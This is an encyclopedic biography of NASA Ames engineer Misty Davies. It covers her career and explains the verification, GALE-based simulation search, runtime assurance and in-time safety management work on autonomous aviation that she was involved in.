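# Misty Davies: a NASA career in aviation safety and the assurance of autonomous systems

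## Education, NASA appointments and present role

Misty Davies is an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center in Moffett Field, California, who works on the safety of flight software and of aircraft that fly with less human control. She came to engineering in her mid-twenties, earned a master's degree and a doctorate at Stanford University, and became a NASA employee in August 2009. Since then she has done research, managed an aviation safety project and held senior posts in a research division. According to NASA's *Dr. Misty Davies* (2024), her career has focused on tools and techniques for the safety assurance of increasingly autonomous systems, which make more of the decisions that people used to make, though not necessarily all of them.

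### Assurance, V&V and certification

Verification is the check that a system meets its requirements. For example, the designers of an autopilot function that holds an airliner at the altitude the pilot has selected might require the aircraft to stay within 100 feet of that altitude in cruise. To verify this, engineers would run the software through thousands of simulated flights, with gusts, heavy loads and faulty sensors, then fly it in a test aircraft, comparing the altitude error with the 100-foot limit each time.

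Validation checks that the system does what its users need. Suppose that in rough air the autopilot keeps within its 100 feet by pitching the nose up and down so hard that the cabin crew fall over. It passes verification because the requirement covers only altitude, but it fails validation because no airline could use it. The fault is in the requirement, so further testing against that requirement would not expose it. Engineers usually treat the two checks together, as verification and validation (V&V).

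Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the autopilot, the test results are evidence. The argument connects them to the conclusion by showing that the simulated gusts are as bad as the weather on the route, that the sensors fail in the ways the tests assumed, and that the pilots will notice and switch the function off if it misbehaves anyway. The definition includes the use because the argument depends on it. If the same software were used in a cargo aircraft with nobody aboard, the test results would still be valid, but there would be no pilots to switch the function off, so someone would have to find new evidence or a new safeguard.

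Certification is a regulator's formal finding that an aircraft or a part of it meets the safety rules. In the United States, the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA researches certification methods but does not certify airliners.

In *Misty Davies*, a NASA page that combines a personal essay with a short biography, Davies describes her work more simply as finding out how to make sure that flight programs "really do what they are supposed to do". The phrase covers both verification and validation, since "supposed to" can refer to the written requirement or to what the people on board expect.

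### From Northern Arizona University to Ames

After high school Davies studied musical theatre and education, but she kept dropping out of college to work as a waitress, a veterinary technician and, at one point, a gas station manager. She discovered mechanical engineering while repairing her 1969 Volkswagen Beetle. The car was 30 years old, so this was in about 1999. She took up the subject at Northern Arizona University and began her first NASA research project a year into her studies. She writes that she only hoped to earn some extra pocket money from it.

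The project concerned the flow of air around cargo boxes slung beneath helicopters. Air cannot follow a box's sharp edges, so the flow breaks away from the sides and leaves an unsteady wake, and the forces on the box keep changing. *Flight Test and Simulation of a Cargo Container Slung Load in Forward Flight* reports joint work by the US Army, the Technion in Israel and Northern Arizona University on a container of 6 by 6 by 8 feet slung under a Black Hawk helicopter. Instability limited the helicopter and container to speeds well below what the engines could have reached. The researchers simulated the container's behaviour using wind-tunnel data, flight tests and computer calculations of the airflow.

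In 2002 a student team at Northern Arizona University, guided by its engineering faculty and by Luigi Cicolani at Ames, proposed a fin at the rear of the container to stop the wind from spinning it. The team's *Slung Load Stabilization Design* does not mention Davies, and her essay gives the subject of her own project but not its methods or results. The two studies therefore illustrate the problem but not what she contributed to solving it.

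Within two years of starting the project, Davies was winning awards for her research and had a fellowship to study engineering at Stanford. Fellowships paid for the rest of her education. She lists a Stanford Graduate Fellowship, a National Science Foundation Graduate Research Fellowship and a dissertation fellowship from the American Association of University Women, and she attributes this support mainly to the research she did with NASA as an undergraduate.

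NASA's biography lists aerospace engineering and mechanical engineering as the fields of her two Stanford degrees, but doesn't specify which degree was in which field. Neither the biography nor the essay includes a thesis title or the years of her degrees. Davies writes that she rejoined Ames in 2008 "immediately upon graduation", so she probably received her doctorate that year or just before. The biography also mentions, without dates, that she studied how albatrosses cross the ocean without flapping their wings and why rubber is so stretchy.

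While at Stanford, Davies interned at Ames, where the NASA engineer Karen Gundy-Burlet mentored her in adaptive control. An ordinary flight controller follows fixed rules for, say, how far to move the elevator to correct a given error in pitch. An adaptive controller changes those rules in flight when the aircraft stops responding as expected, for instance after damage to a wing. This could save a damaged aircraft, but it makes assurance harder because the controller, once it has adapted, differs somewhat from the one engineers tested on the ground. Davies continued to work on the subject. *Misty D. Davies*, a bibliographic listing with at least ten of her papers from 2010 to 2022, includes one from 2012 on validating a simulation of adaptive flight control.

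She returned in 2008 as a contractor, and NASA hired her as an employee in August 2009. In the essay she describes her work "today" as finding and solving problems in next-generation flight software. Davies (2014), a copy of the essay on a blog, is dated 1 March 2014, so the description applies to her first years on the staff and may not reflect her present duties.

### The division, the project and the programme

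Her later titles come from three kinds of NASA organisation, and they make little sense until one knows how these fit together.

The Intelligent Systems Division at Ames is a research division, a permanent unit of a NASA centre made up of staff with related skills. In January 2009, between Davies's return to Ames and her hiring, NASA put its size at about 300 employees, contractors and student interns. NASA's *Intelligent Systems Division* web page gave the count as over 400 in early August 2026 and, after a rewrite, as "300+" in late November. Of the division's four research areas, Robust Software Engineering is the closest to Davies's subject. Its staff work on the quality and reliability of software for space, aviation and wildfire management. Most of the division's work has little to do with airliners. Its featured work includes free-flying robots inside the International Space Station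 and software for a lunar rover.

The System-Wide Safety (SWS) project develops methods for managing the safety of present and future air traffic. Aviation is changing to make flight more efficient and accessible while demand rises, and NASA's *System-Wide Safety Project* states the goal as enabling that change "to be done safely at every step". Projects often bring together people from several NASA centres. The project's 2021 flyer gives the address of Langley Research Center in Virginia, but Davies, who managed the project at the time, has made her career at Ames in California.

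An engineer can belong to both a division and a project. NASA's website lists Hannah Walsh, a computer engineer, as a member of SWS, and she describes herself as a researcher in Robust Software Engineering, which is part of the division. In NASA's *Meet System-Wide Safety's Hannah Walsh*, she credits Davies and Dawn McIntosh with "excellent guidance and mentorship". Walsh started at NASA as an intern and became a civil servant after her doctorate, much as Davies had.

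At NASA, a programme oversees a group of projects and reports to a mission directorate at headquarters. SWS belongs to the Airspace Operations and Safety Program, which was under the Aeronautics Research directorate for most of Davies's career. On 22 May 2026 NASA announced that it was combining that directorate with the one for space technology, as SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Announces Major Reorganization* (2026) reported. The new directorate covers aeronautics, space technology, and nuclear power and propulsion, according to NASA's *Research and Technology Mission Directorate*. The programme kept its name, at least at first. NASA filed Whiting's article of 23 September, *NASA Modernizes Commercial Airline Systems* (2026), under both the programme and the new directorate.

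### Posts and honours since 2020

In late 2020 Davies was deputy project manager of SWS. She described the role in Fierce Electronics' *As autonomous aviation systems advance, NASA seeks to keep the skies safe*, an interview from shortly before a conference panel she was to moderate on 16 December. She called it one of those "the-buck-stops-here" jobs and said she spent most of her time with the project manager, solving whatever major problems came up. The two of them planned the project by putting together work packages, each a defined piece of work addressing a technical gap, and then had to find the resources and keep to the milestones. She also represented the project to other agencies, industry, universities and the public. She had between four and thirteen scheduled meetings a day. Occasionally she got an hour or two of purely technical work, though by then her students did most of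 that.

From about 2020, Davies's name on a project document may reflect management as much as research, and SWS's results are not necessarily her own.

By November 2021 she was the project manager, with Kyle Ellis as her deputy, according to NASA's one-page flyer *A New Era in Aviation Is Here!* (2021). The flyer describes the project's main aim as an In-Time Aviation Safety Management System (IASMS), a planned system that detects, assesses and reduces risks soon enough to prevent an accident. How long she ran the project is uncertain. Ellis later became manager, with Summer Brandt as deputy, and by June 2026 Brandt was acting manager and Ellis was an advisor.

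On 8 February 2024, the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, the professional society for aerospace engineers in the United States, announced Davies as one of that year's Fellows (AIAA, 2024). It confers the grade for "notable and valuable contributions" to the field. According to Aerospace America, the institute's magazine, nominees must already be Associate Fellows, and 2,064 Fellows had been elected so far. The first elections were in 1934, so the average is about 23 a year. Davies attended the ceremony in Washington in May.

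She held two posts when NASA last updated its notice of the fellowship in December 2024. She helped lead the Intelligent Systems Division as Associate Chief for Aeronautics Systems, and was also Technical Advisor for Assurance and Safety to the Airspace Operations and Safety Program, one level above the project she had managed. The notice gives no starting date or description of duties for either post.

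AIAA's *Technical Activities Division Org Chart* for 2025–2026, last updated on 12 March 2026, also lists her as Deputy Director for Intra-Group Collaboration in the institute's Information Systems Group. The group covers eight technical fields, including software, digital avionics, intelligent systems and human-machine teaming (dividing work between people and automation so that together they perform a task safely). Natasha Neogi, the senior technical advisor for assurance on SWS, is another of the group's deputy directors.

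### The present role

Davies also led the division at some point, though the evidence for this is thin. A copy of the division's web page stored in December 2025 lists her as acting division chief. By 2 August 2026 NASA's own page listed Richard Papasin in that position, and it still did on 25 November. His official NASA biography, *Richard Papasin*, confirms the title but does not give the date of his appointment or mention Davies. If both versions of the division's page were current when stored, she left the post between December 2025 and the start of August 2026. It is not known when she took up the post or why she left.

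Davies's most recent dated NASA title is a different one, Safety Liaison for the System-Wide Safety Project. It appears in NASA's *System-Wide Safety Project Leadership*, last updated on 22 June 2026. The list does not describe the role, so it is unclear whether it is full-time work or one duty among several. NASA's profile of Hannah Walsh has the same date, so someone may have edited many pages at once that day, and Davies may have become Safety Liaison well before then.

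As of early December 2026, Davies's best-supported current role at NASA is Safety Liaison for SWS. Papasin leads the division. It is uncertain whether Davies is still its associate chief or still advises the programme, because the evidence for both posts dates from December 2024.

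## Computational studies of flight software and aircraft operations

Engineers can rarely run a flight simulation with every possible combination of inputs. A simulation with ten inputs, such as wind speed, aircraft weight and the number of tasks facing the pilots, has ten billion combinations if each input can take ten values. One landing simulation at Ames took eight seconds a run, and at that speed trying them all would take about 2,500 years. Testers therefore have to choose which combinations to run, and several of the papers Davies published between 2010 and 2016 are about how to choose them well.

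The earliest paper listed in *Misty D. Davies* is a 2010 article in the journal Automated Software Engineering. *Towards Validation of an Adaptive Flight Control Simulation Using Statistical Emulation*, a 2012 Infotech@Aerospace conference paper, covers the subject in which Karen Gundy-Burlet had mentored Davies. Because the controller adapts, its response to a gust can depend on earlier events in the flight. Testers therefore have to vary both the order and the severity of events, and the number of combinations grows quickly.

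An emulator is a statistical model that stands in for a slow simulation. Engineers run the simulation for a limited set of inputs, fit the emulator to the results and use it to predict the results for other inputs. Many emulators also estimate how far off each prediction might be, so engineers can run the simulation next where the uncertainty is greatest. Emulators work best when similar inputs give similar results. If a controller becomes unstable only in a narrow range of gusts, and no run falls in that range, the emulator may predict a smooth flight there with a small estimated error.

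### How GALE works

Krall, Menzies and Davies (2015), in *GALE*, presented a different method, Geometric Active Learning, which searches for good inputs while running the simulation as few times as possible. Joseph Krall worked on it for his doctorate at West Virginia University under Tim Menzies, and Davies mentored him during a summer internship at Ames. In his thesis, *Faster Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization via GALE, the Geometric Active Learner*, Krall (2014) thanks her for help with the aircraft research but does not say what part she had in designing the algorithm.

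GALE is for problems with several conflicting goals. Suppose an airline wants its pilots to forget and delay fewer tasks. With setting A they forget 2 tasks and delay 10, with B they forget 4 and delay 6, and with C they forget 5 and delay 12. C is worse than A on both goals, so A dominates it. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because each is better on one goal. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates, and choosing among them means deciding how much of one goal to give up for another.

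A candidate is one complete set of inputs. Nair, Yu and Menzies (2017), in *FLASH*, summarise GALE in a paper on a later method. Together with the thesis, their summary gives these steps:

1. Generate a population of random candidates. GALE used 100.
2. Pick two candidates that are far apart, to serve as poles. A shortcut known as FastMap starts from any candidate, finds the one furthest from it, and then finds the one furthest from that. This avoids measuring all 4,950 pairs.
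3. Project every other candidate onto the line between the poles.
4. Sort the candidates by their position on the line and split them into two equal halves.
5. Run the simulation for the two poles only. If one pole is better, discard the half nearer the other one.
6. Repeat the process on what remains until the groups are small. Then move the candidates in each group towards the better of its two poles.
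7. Bring the population back up to size and begin the next generation.

The projection needs only distances between inputs, so it costs no simulation runs. Call the distance between the poles *c*, and a candidate's distances from the first and second poles *a* and *b*. The aim is to find *x*, the candidate's position along the line, measured from the first pole. If the candidate lies at a height *h* off the line, Pythagoras's theorem gives a² = x² + h² and b² = (c − x)² + h². Subtracting the second equation from the first removes *h* and leaves a² − b² = 2cx − c². Therefore:

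x = (a² + c² − b²) / 2c

For a candidate with a = 3, b = 4 and c = 5, x = (9 + 25 − 16) / 10 = 1.8, so it projects to a point on the line 1.8 units from the first pole and 3.2 from the second. Whether GALE keeps it depends on where the other candidates fall, because GALE splits the set by rank along the line rather than at the midpoint.

According to Krall, a population of N candidates needs at most 2 log₂ N evaluations per generation. For 100 candidates that is about 13, whereas a conventional method would evaluate all 100. GALE saves these evaluations by assuming that each pole fairly represents its half of the set. If an excellent candidate lies near a poor pole, GALE discards it without running it. It can discard a dangerous candidate in the same way, which matters more to a tester who has reversed the goals to look for failures.

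### GALE against its rivals

Krall compared GALE with NSGA-II and SPEA2, two widely used evolutionary algorithms. Both keep a population of candidates, combine pairs of them, change some inputs at random, evaluate the results and keep the best. They differ mainly in how they rank candidates, since NSGA-II sorts them into bands by dominance and SPEA2 scores each one by the strength of those that dominate it. Because the changes are random, both algorithms use many runs to evaluate candidates they then discard.

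He used 24 test models. One was the landing simulation from Ames. Three were versions of POM3, which simulates how software teams decide what to work on next, and the other 20 were standard mathematical problems.

| Test models | Time for one search | Quality of GALE's solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Landing simulation | GALE 6–20 minutes, rivals 3–5 hours | Equal |
| POM3 (3 versions) | GALE 2–10 seconds, rivals 4–110 seconds | Equal |
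| Mathematical problems with constraints (7) | GALE up to about 2 seconds slower than NSGA-II | Better overall |
| Mathematical problems without constraints (13) | GALE up to about 2 seconds slower than NSGA-II | Better overall |

Krall reports a roughly hundredfold saving in evaluations in all four groups. He describes the time saved on the landing simulation the same way, but his own figures show a smaller, though still large, saving, by a factor of between 9 and 50. If the simulation took up nearly all of the search time, GALE ran it roughly 45 to 150 times per search and its rivals 1,350 to 2,250 times.

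GALE did worst on three of the mathematical problems, ZDT1, ZDT2 and ZDT3. It was slower than the other algorithms by at most 1.6 seconds and had trouble matching the quality of their solutions. The lost time hardly matters, because each evaluation takes only about 0.04 milliseconds and evaluating fewer candidates saves almost nothing. The trouble with quality is more worrying, because these problems each have 30 inputs, while the landing simulation has four and POM3 has nine. Krall suspected that the number of inputs was the cause and recommended tests on larger models. Until someone runs those tests, GALE's success on the four-input landing simulation is weak evidence that it would work on a flight simulation with dozens of inputs.

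Later work by Menzies and others, without Davies, dropped much of GALE's design. Nair and colleagues report that moving candidates towards the better pole mattered less than starting with a large population. A successor called SWAY therefore skipped the moves and started with 10,000 random candidates instead of 100. It kept the poles and the projection, and evaluated two candidates at each split plus everything in the last small group, about 127 in all.

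FLASH dropped the poles as well. It evaluates 20 random candidates and fits a decision tree for each goal, which predicts a score from a series of questions about the inputs. The trees then score all the untried candidates, and FLASH runs only the most promising one before fitting the trees again. It stops after ten runs that fail to improve its set of best solutions. This is close to emulation, with the trees as a faster substitute for the simulation. FLASH needed fewer evaluations than the other methods on 23 of 28 software-engineering models, and its solutions were often about as good. The comparison included SWAY, NSGA-II and SPEA2 but not GALE, so it provides only indirect evidence of how much FLASH improved on GALE.

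### Pilots' problems during landing

In 2016 Davies published *Learning Mitigations for Pilot Issues When Landing Aircraft* in IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems. Krall had already studied the subject in his thesis, using a simulation he prepared for GALE during two months at Ames in the summer of 2013. The figures below are from the thesis and may differ from those in the article.

The simulation covers a continuous descent approach, in which an aircraft comes down smoothly with a single clearance. In a conventional approach, it descends in steps and the pilots request clearance for each one, which takes longer, burns more fuel and makes more noise over the city. The simulation combines the physics of the aircraft with a model of how pilots divide their attention. Krall says the crash of an Asiana airliner at San Francisco that summer inspired the model. In his account, which is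 not the finding of an accident investigation, the pilots had more tasks than they could handle and forgot to keep up their airspeed.

The simulation has four inputs:

- **Scenario:** a normal approach, a late start to the descent, an unexpected change of route, or a tailwind.
- **Automation:** at the highest level, the computer processes most flight instructions. At the middle level, the pilot processes them and programs the computer. At the lowest, the pilot programs the computer to handle only some of them.
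- **Monitoring style:** opportunistic pilots attend only to the most critical functions. Tactical pilots go through most of the available checks, and strategic pilots go through all of them and try to anticipate what comes next.
- **Taskload limit:** the number of tasks a pilot can handle at once before some suffer delays or errors or slip the pilot's mind. Krall tried limits from one to eight.

The five goals were to reduce the numbers of forgotten, delayed and interrupted tasks, the total delay time, and the time spent on interruptions. For each taskload limit, Krall compared GALE's solutions with the median of 1,000 runs that used arbitrary inputs.

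GALE greatly improved the scores at low limits, but there was little to gain at high limits, where the scores were already good. For pilots who could handle only one task at a time, 88% of its recommendations were for the highest level of automation. For pilots who could handle two or more, it most often recommended the middle level. It recommended opportunistic monitoring for limits of one to three and tactical monitoring for limits of four or more. It almost never recommended strategic monitoring or the lowest level of automation.

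Krall then removed opportunistic monitoring from the options. GALE could no longer find any improvement for pilots with a limit of one, and these pilots forgot roughly 22 tasks and delayed roughly 72. In this model, the main way to help overloaded pilots was therefore to give them fewer instruments to check.

With all the options available, GALE's counts of forgotten, delayed and interrupted tasks were worst at a limit of four tasks. This looks odd, because pilots who can handle more tasks should forget fewer. Krall links the result to the switch from opportunistic to tactical monitoring at four, but opportunistic monitoring was still available there. Unless a higher limit can do harm in the model, the settings that worked at three should have worked at least as well at four, so GALE may have missed them.

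As the thesis lists them, the scenario, automation and monitoring options make only 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations at each taskload limit, few enough to test them all. Running all 36 once would take about five minutes, while the average GALE search in this study took about 16 (320 searches in 83 hours of computing time). If chance affects the simulation's results, each combination would need several runs, but the task would still be manageable. The landing simulation was therefore a useful trial for GALE, though at this size it did not need such a method. Krall planned to add more inputs, which would strengthen the case for using one.

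The recommendations are also hard to apply to real crews. An airline can choose the level of automation but not the wind, and Krall treats the taskload limit and the monitoring style as outside anyone's control. The scoring can also favor pilots who check their instruments less, because every check counts as a task that can be forgotten. The model partly accounts for this, since a pilot who notices a deviation late has extra work to correct it. But the goals did not include how far the aircraft strayed from its course, altitude or acceleration, or whether the flaps were down for landing. Krall listed these as future additions. Without them, a crew could score well while missing something serious, such as the airspeed, which Krall thought the crew at San Francisco had failed to watch.

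Real pilots also tire, talk to each other and change how they monitor as a situation develops. A simulation can reproduce this behaviour only as far as its designers have understood and modelled it. Krall called for further work to validate the findings, including a study of the taskload limits at which crews actually fly. Trials with pilots in a flight simulator would be the natural next step, since they would show whether crews who monitor less cope better.

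### Sampling and proof

Sampling means running a system on some of its possible inputs. One failed run reveals a fault, but however many runs succeed, the next could still fail. If 1,000 independent random runs all succeed, the failure rate is below about 0.3%, or three divided by the number of runs, with 95% confidence. Showing in the same way that the rate is below one in a billion would take about three billion successful runs, or about 760 years at eight seconds per run.

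Even that calculation is valid only if the runs are a random sample of the conditions the aircraft will meet. GALE concentrates its runs where it predicts good results, which lets it find solutions quickly but means its results cannot be used for this kind of estimate.

To prove formally that an autopilot never commands too steep a dive, an engineer describes its logic mathematically and shows that the property follows for every altitude and speed the description allows. Davies has published at two conferences on such methods, Verified Software: Theories, Tools, Experiments (2012) and Formal Methods (2015).

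Other researchers have shown how proof can apply to pilots as well as software. Bolton and Bass used model checking to study a pilot going through the "Before Landing" checklist, which includes arming the spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift after touchdown. In model checking, a program examines every state a model can reach. If it finds a sequence of events that breaks a safety rule, it returns that sequence as a counterexample. Bolton and Bass modelled the checklist together with the pilot's behaviour, the automation and the controls, and explored how design changes could affect the safe use of the spoilers.

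A proof of this kind is only as good as the model. If, in the model, a pilot who stops to answer the radio always returns to the right checklist item, the checker will never examine a case in which the pilot skips one, however thoroughly it searches. Models for proof also tend to be simple, because the number of states grows rapidly with each added detail. A simulation can include much more of the aerodynamics and often the actual flight software, though it too depends on its designers' assumptions. Engineers can use the two together by replaying a counterexample in a detailed simulation to see whether the failure still occurs.

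## Workshop findings and project plans for assuring autonomy

Simulation and proof both examine a system before it flies. In January 2016 NASA researchers held a two-day workshop in San Diego to discuss whether these methods would work for aircraft that make many of their own decisions, and what research was still needed. *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016) documents the discussion. Guillaume Brat and Dimitra Giannakopoulou worked with Davies at Ames, and the fourth author, Natasha Neogi, worked at Langley.

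### The 2016 workshop

Nearly 90 people took part, from NASA, the Air Force, universities, the German Aerospace Center and companies such as Honeywell and Lockheed Martin. The participant list includes only one person from the Federal Aviation Administration, and at the end several participants asked for regulators to be more involved.

Each of the four sessions lasted half a day. The first covered how to describe autonomous systems and write requirements for them. In the second, two university engineers explained how they had built drones and got permission to fly them, and the participants then split into groups. The third covered human-machine interaction, uncertainty and unreliable communications, and the fourth covered assurance tools.

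Davies joined an eleven-person group on human-machine teaming. The group noted that people rely too much on automation that works very well and distrust automation that doesn't work well enough. The notes do not attribute these remarks to anyone, so they don't show what Davies argued.

The organisers selected eight key findings from the participants' remarks and warned that the list was not comprehensive. These are not Davies's personal theses:

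1. Verify what a system must not do, rather than what it will do.
2. Build probability into V&V, because autonomous systems and their surroundings are uncertain.
3. Work out what would change if regulators licensed autonomous systems, as they license drivers, instead of certifying them.
4. Develop new V&V methods for systems that learn or adapt.
5. Develop cheaper V&V methods for software whose logic lies in the models used to generate it more than in the code.
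6. Address human-machine teaming, which participants saw as the largest barrier to certification standards.
7. Take cyber-security seriously, although it was unclear whether certification standards should cover it.
8. Learn from the car and robotics industries.

### A drone at the fence

The first finding, which came up in many sessions, was that nobody can test an autonomous aircraft in every condition it will meet, but engineers may be able to list the things it must never do and prevent them. One way to do this is runtime assurance, in which a monitor checks the system as it operates and switches to a safe fallback when the system nears unsafe behaviour.

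Suppose a drone surveys a farm beside a motorway. A geofence, a boundary on the drone's map, marks the edge of the farm. The drone's planning software may choose any route inside it. A separate monitor reads the drone's position and speed many times a second and works out how much room it would need to stop. If the drone flies straight at the fence at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and brakes at rate *a*, and its position could be wrong by *e*, it needs:

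d = vt + v²/2a + e

A drone flying at 15 metres per second, with a one-second delay, braking of 3 metres per second squared and a position error of 5 metres, needs 15 + 37.5 + 5 = 57.5 metres to stop safely. When the fence is that close, the monitor cuts off the planner and a simple fallback program brakes and lands the drone. At 5 metres per second, the cutoff distance would be about 14 metres.

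This design is attractive because the monitor and the fallback are small enough to verify thoroughly, however complicated the planner is. Christoph Torens of the German Aerospace Center argued that, with such a monitor, it doesn't matter whether the rest of the system is autonomous. Kerianne Gross of the Air Force Research Laboratory described a similar safeguard that takes control of the F-16 fighter to avoid a collision. Pilots had accepted it, and she saw "almost too much trust" in it.

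The monitor can fail too. Suppose the planner would cross the fence once in 1,000 flights and the monitor misses one in 10,000 crossings. If the two failures are independent, the drone escapes once in 10 million flights. But if both use the same GPS receiver, and it gives a badly wrong position once in 100,000 flights, the planner may cross the fence while the monitor still places the drone inside it. The drone then escapes about 100 times as often. Steven Young of Langley described a small box for drones that addresses this problem by finding the drone's position in two independent ways.

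A faulty fallback is harder to deal with, because what is safe depends on where the drone is. Landing may be safe over a field but not over the motorway, and hovering works only until the battery runs out. One participant asked how to be sure that the fallback led to a safe state, and the workshop produced no general answer. Joerg Dittrich, also of the German Aerospace Center, gave the example of a drone that releases a parachute when it malfunctions, which reduces the damage but does not ensure that the drone lands somewhere safe.

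A geofence also does not prevent harms that nobody thought to list. For example, the drone could hit a farm worker while staying inside the farm. Mats Heimdahl of the University of Minnesota told the workshop that autonomy was more a problem of validation than of verification, because the hard part was getting the requirements right.

### Licensing a machine

Participants repeatedly discussed human pilots, whom regulators allow to fly even though they don't always respond to a situation in the same way. Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins listed the grounds for trusting them: training, operating experience, proven performance in normal conditions and emergencies, and an exam. An autonomous pilot might qualify in the same way, first in a simulator, then on check flights with simulated engine failures, and then on cargo routes before it carried passengers.

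A test of skill may not predict rare failures. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour but can assume a great deal about how people see and think. A learner who stops for a child at a crossing will almost certainly stop for a child in a dinosaur costume, but software might not. Danette Allen of Langley said that the autonomous systems of the time could not learn by analogy and often failed when a situation was similar but not identical to a familiar one.

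Longer tests would help detect only the more common failures. By the rule used above for random simulation runs, 300 faultless check flights would show only that the failure rate was below about 1%. An undetected flaw would also be present in every aircraft running the same software, whereas human pilots have different weaknesses.

Supporters of licensing could reply that the evidence on people is also limited. Participants asked whether examiners test humans much more thoroughly or simply trust them. This is a fair reason not to demand perfection from machines, but it does not make a machine's test results better at predicting rare events. A licence would be more convincing for an aircraft that also had a runtime monitor, because the test could cover ordinary flying and the monitor could cover some of the rare dangers.

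### Software that learns from data

Existing standards assume that people decide what software should do and write it down. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, promotes quality through a rigorous development process. For example, if a program must sound a warning when an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its landing gear up, engineers can trace that requirement to a few lines of code and test those lines. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. If no test runs a piece of code, a test may be missing, or the code may do something nobody asked for.

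The behaviour of a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image depends on perhaps millions of numbers, which a training program has adjusted to fit thousands of example pictures. No single number corresponds to a requirement. The code that multiplies and adds these numbers is short, and one picture may run nearly all of it, so tests could reach full code coverage without including any pictures taken in fog. Engineers also cannot write down exactly what a runway looks like in every light, so the example pictures partly take the place of the requirement. If they include no snow-covered runways, inspecting the code will not reveal the gap.

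Systems that keep learning in flight raise a further problem because they can change after certification. The organisers wanted a way to verify that such a system does not learn wrong information, "if we could determine what such information is".

Eric Johnson of Georgia Tech and John Valasek of Texas A&M had both flown drones with unconventional controllers. Officials had shown little concern about the controllers because a person could take over, but that argument weakens as people play a smaller part in flying.

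### A safety system for the whole airspace

The In-Time Aviation Safety Management System (IASMS) is a plan to look for risks across many aircraft, including risks that arise from several small problems at once, whereas a runtime monitor protects one aircraft from dangers its designers foresaw. NASA asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review aviation safety management. Their *In-Time Aviation Safety Management* (2018) proposed the system, and NASA began turning the proposal into a working concept.

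Davies wrote an early version with Kyle Ellis and John Koelling of Langley and Paul Krois, a consultant. *In-time System-wide Safety Assurance (ISSA) Concept of Operations and Design Considerations* (Ellis, Koelling and colleagues, 2020) focuses on small aircraft carrying people and goods over cities. It draws on eight workshops, webinars and meetings with industry between August 2019 and January 2020.

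Airlines already have safety management systems, organised processes for finding hazards and checking that the precautions against them work. The IASMS would automate more of this and speed it up. Davies, Koelling and colleagues (2021) explained that the name refers to "in-time" rather than "real-time" safety because many hazards do not need an instant response, so the system only has to act early enough to prevent an incident.

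It would do so in a cycle of monitoring, assessing and mitigating risk. Ellis and colleagues outline how this could work for a failing battery. With some invented numbers, it might go like this:

- **Monitor:** A delivery drone is six minutes from its base and should have 12 minutes of charge left. Its sensors report that the battery is draining unusually fast in the cold. The system also collects data on the wind, the drone's position and the number of people below.
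- **Assess:** A model of the battery and the aircraft predicts that only five minutes of charge remain, so the drone cannot reach its base. There is a crowded car park one minute away and an empty playing field three minutes away.
- **Mitigate:** The system recommends the playing field, which leaves two minutes in reserve. If there is no time to wait for the operator, it may be designed to divert the drone itself.

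Over the following months, the system could also compare flights across the fleet. If batteries of a certain age often drained early in cold weather, the operator could replace them sooner. The concept excludes sudden catastrophic equipment failures, such as an engine breaking apart, so it probably wouldn't cover a battery that exploded without warning.

The authors also had to consider how safe city flights should be. In 2018 American general aviation, which includes most private flying, had 1.029 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, air taxis making ten-minute trips would have one fatal accident in about 583,000 trips. A city with 1,000 trips a day would have one roughly every 19 months. Ellis and colleagues report the National Academies' view that such a rate would not be viable. They also note that the usual way of ranking risks, by probability and consequence, works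 poorly for new kinds of aircraft because estimates of probability have few past flights to draw on.

Davies co-wrote the later papers described here, which adapted the concept to other users. *A Future In-time Aviation Safety Management System (IASMS) Perspective* (Ellis, Prinzel and colleagues, 2022) considers airlines, whose existing systems need a lot of labour and cannot easily handle growing amounts of data. Ellis, Prinzel and colleagues also wrote about small charter and cargo operators, which at the time did not need a formal safety management system. Mbaye, Jones and Davies (2022) applied the process to firefighting aircraft in *Process Flow Modeling for an In-Time Aviation Safety Management System*.

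Lance Prinzel, a Langley researcher, led the work on people's role in the system. *Human Interfaces and Management of Information (HIMI) Challenges* (Prinzel, Krois and colleagues, 2022) discusses how to present safety information to people as software takes over more of the analysis. A sequel, *The Adaptable and Resilient Safety System* (Prinzel, Krois and colleagues, 2024), examines the human factor in future versions of the IASMS. Davies is the seventh of eight authors on the first paper and the eighth of thirteen on the sequel, but the author lists don't show who contributed which ideas.

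Nearly all of this was still a plan in 2025. In *Tracing NASA Contributions toward Aviation Safety Stakeholder Guidance*, Vidrine, Infeld and colleagues (2025) place the SWS project in the early phase of concept and technology development and credit Davies as a member of the team that developed the concept. Nobody had built the whole system, but researchers had tested some parts with small drones in an urban scenario, including software for managing airspace, keeping aircraft apart and avoiding obstacles. These tests show that parts of the system can run together on a small scale, but not that it would prevent accidents in busy airspace.

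*An In-time Aviation Safety Management System Concept of Operations* (Krois, 2025) presented a schedule running to about 2050, when the system is supposed to adapt to new threats. In 2021, Davies and her co-authors left some basic questions for the aviation community, such as the minimum amount of data the system needs and whether the operator, an outside supplier or the regulator is responsible for each safety function.

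### The 2016 questions ten years on

The clearest progress since the workshop has been in tools. SWS closed its work on assuring complex autonomous systems at a meeting in Washington on 24 April 2025. Brat, in *Ames Autonomous Systems Assurance*, counted more than ten tools that his group and its partners had created or updated, and several of them match findings from 2016:

| Need identified in 2016 | Tool | What it does |
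|---|---|---|
| Verifying what a system must not do | FRET | Turns requirements written in restricted English into formal logic, from which other tools can build runtime monitors |
| Reasoning about probability | FRET | Now also accepts requirements that include probabilities |
| Checking model-based software | CoCoSim | Analyses models made in Simulink, a common engineering program |
| Checking learned behaviour | SafeDNN | Analyses neural networks, for example to find which inputs safely lead to a desired output |

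Another tool, AdaStress, uses machine learning to search a simulation for the most likely route to a failure. General Electric added it to its testing software. Davies managed SWS for part of this period, but Brat does not list her among the tools' researchers. Her Ames colleague Agogino (2024) and twelve co-authors covered similar topics in the memorandum *Challenges and proposed solutions to development and assurance of autonomy in aviation*, but the library catalogue does not name the co-authors, so there is no basis for crediting Davies with it.

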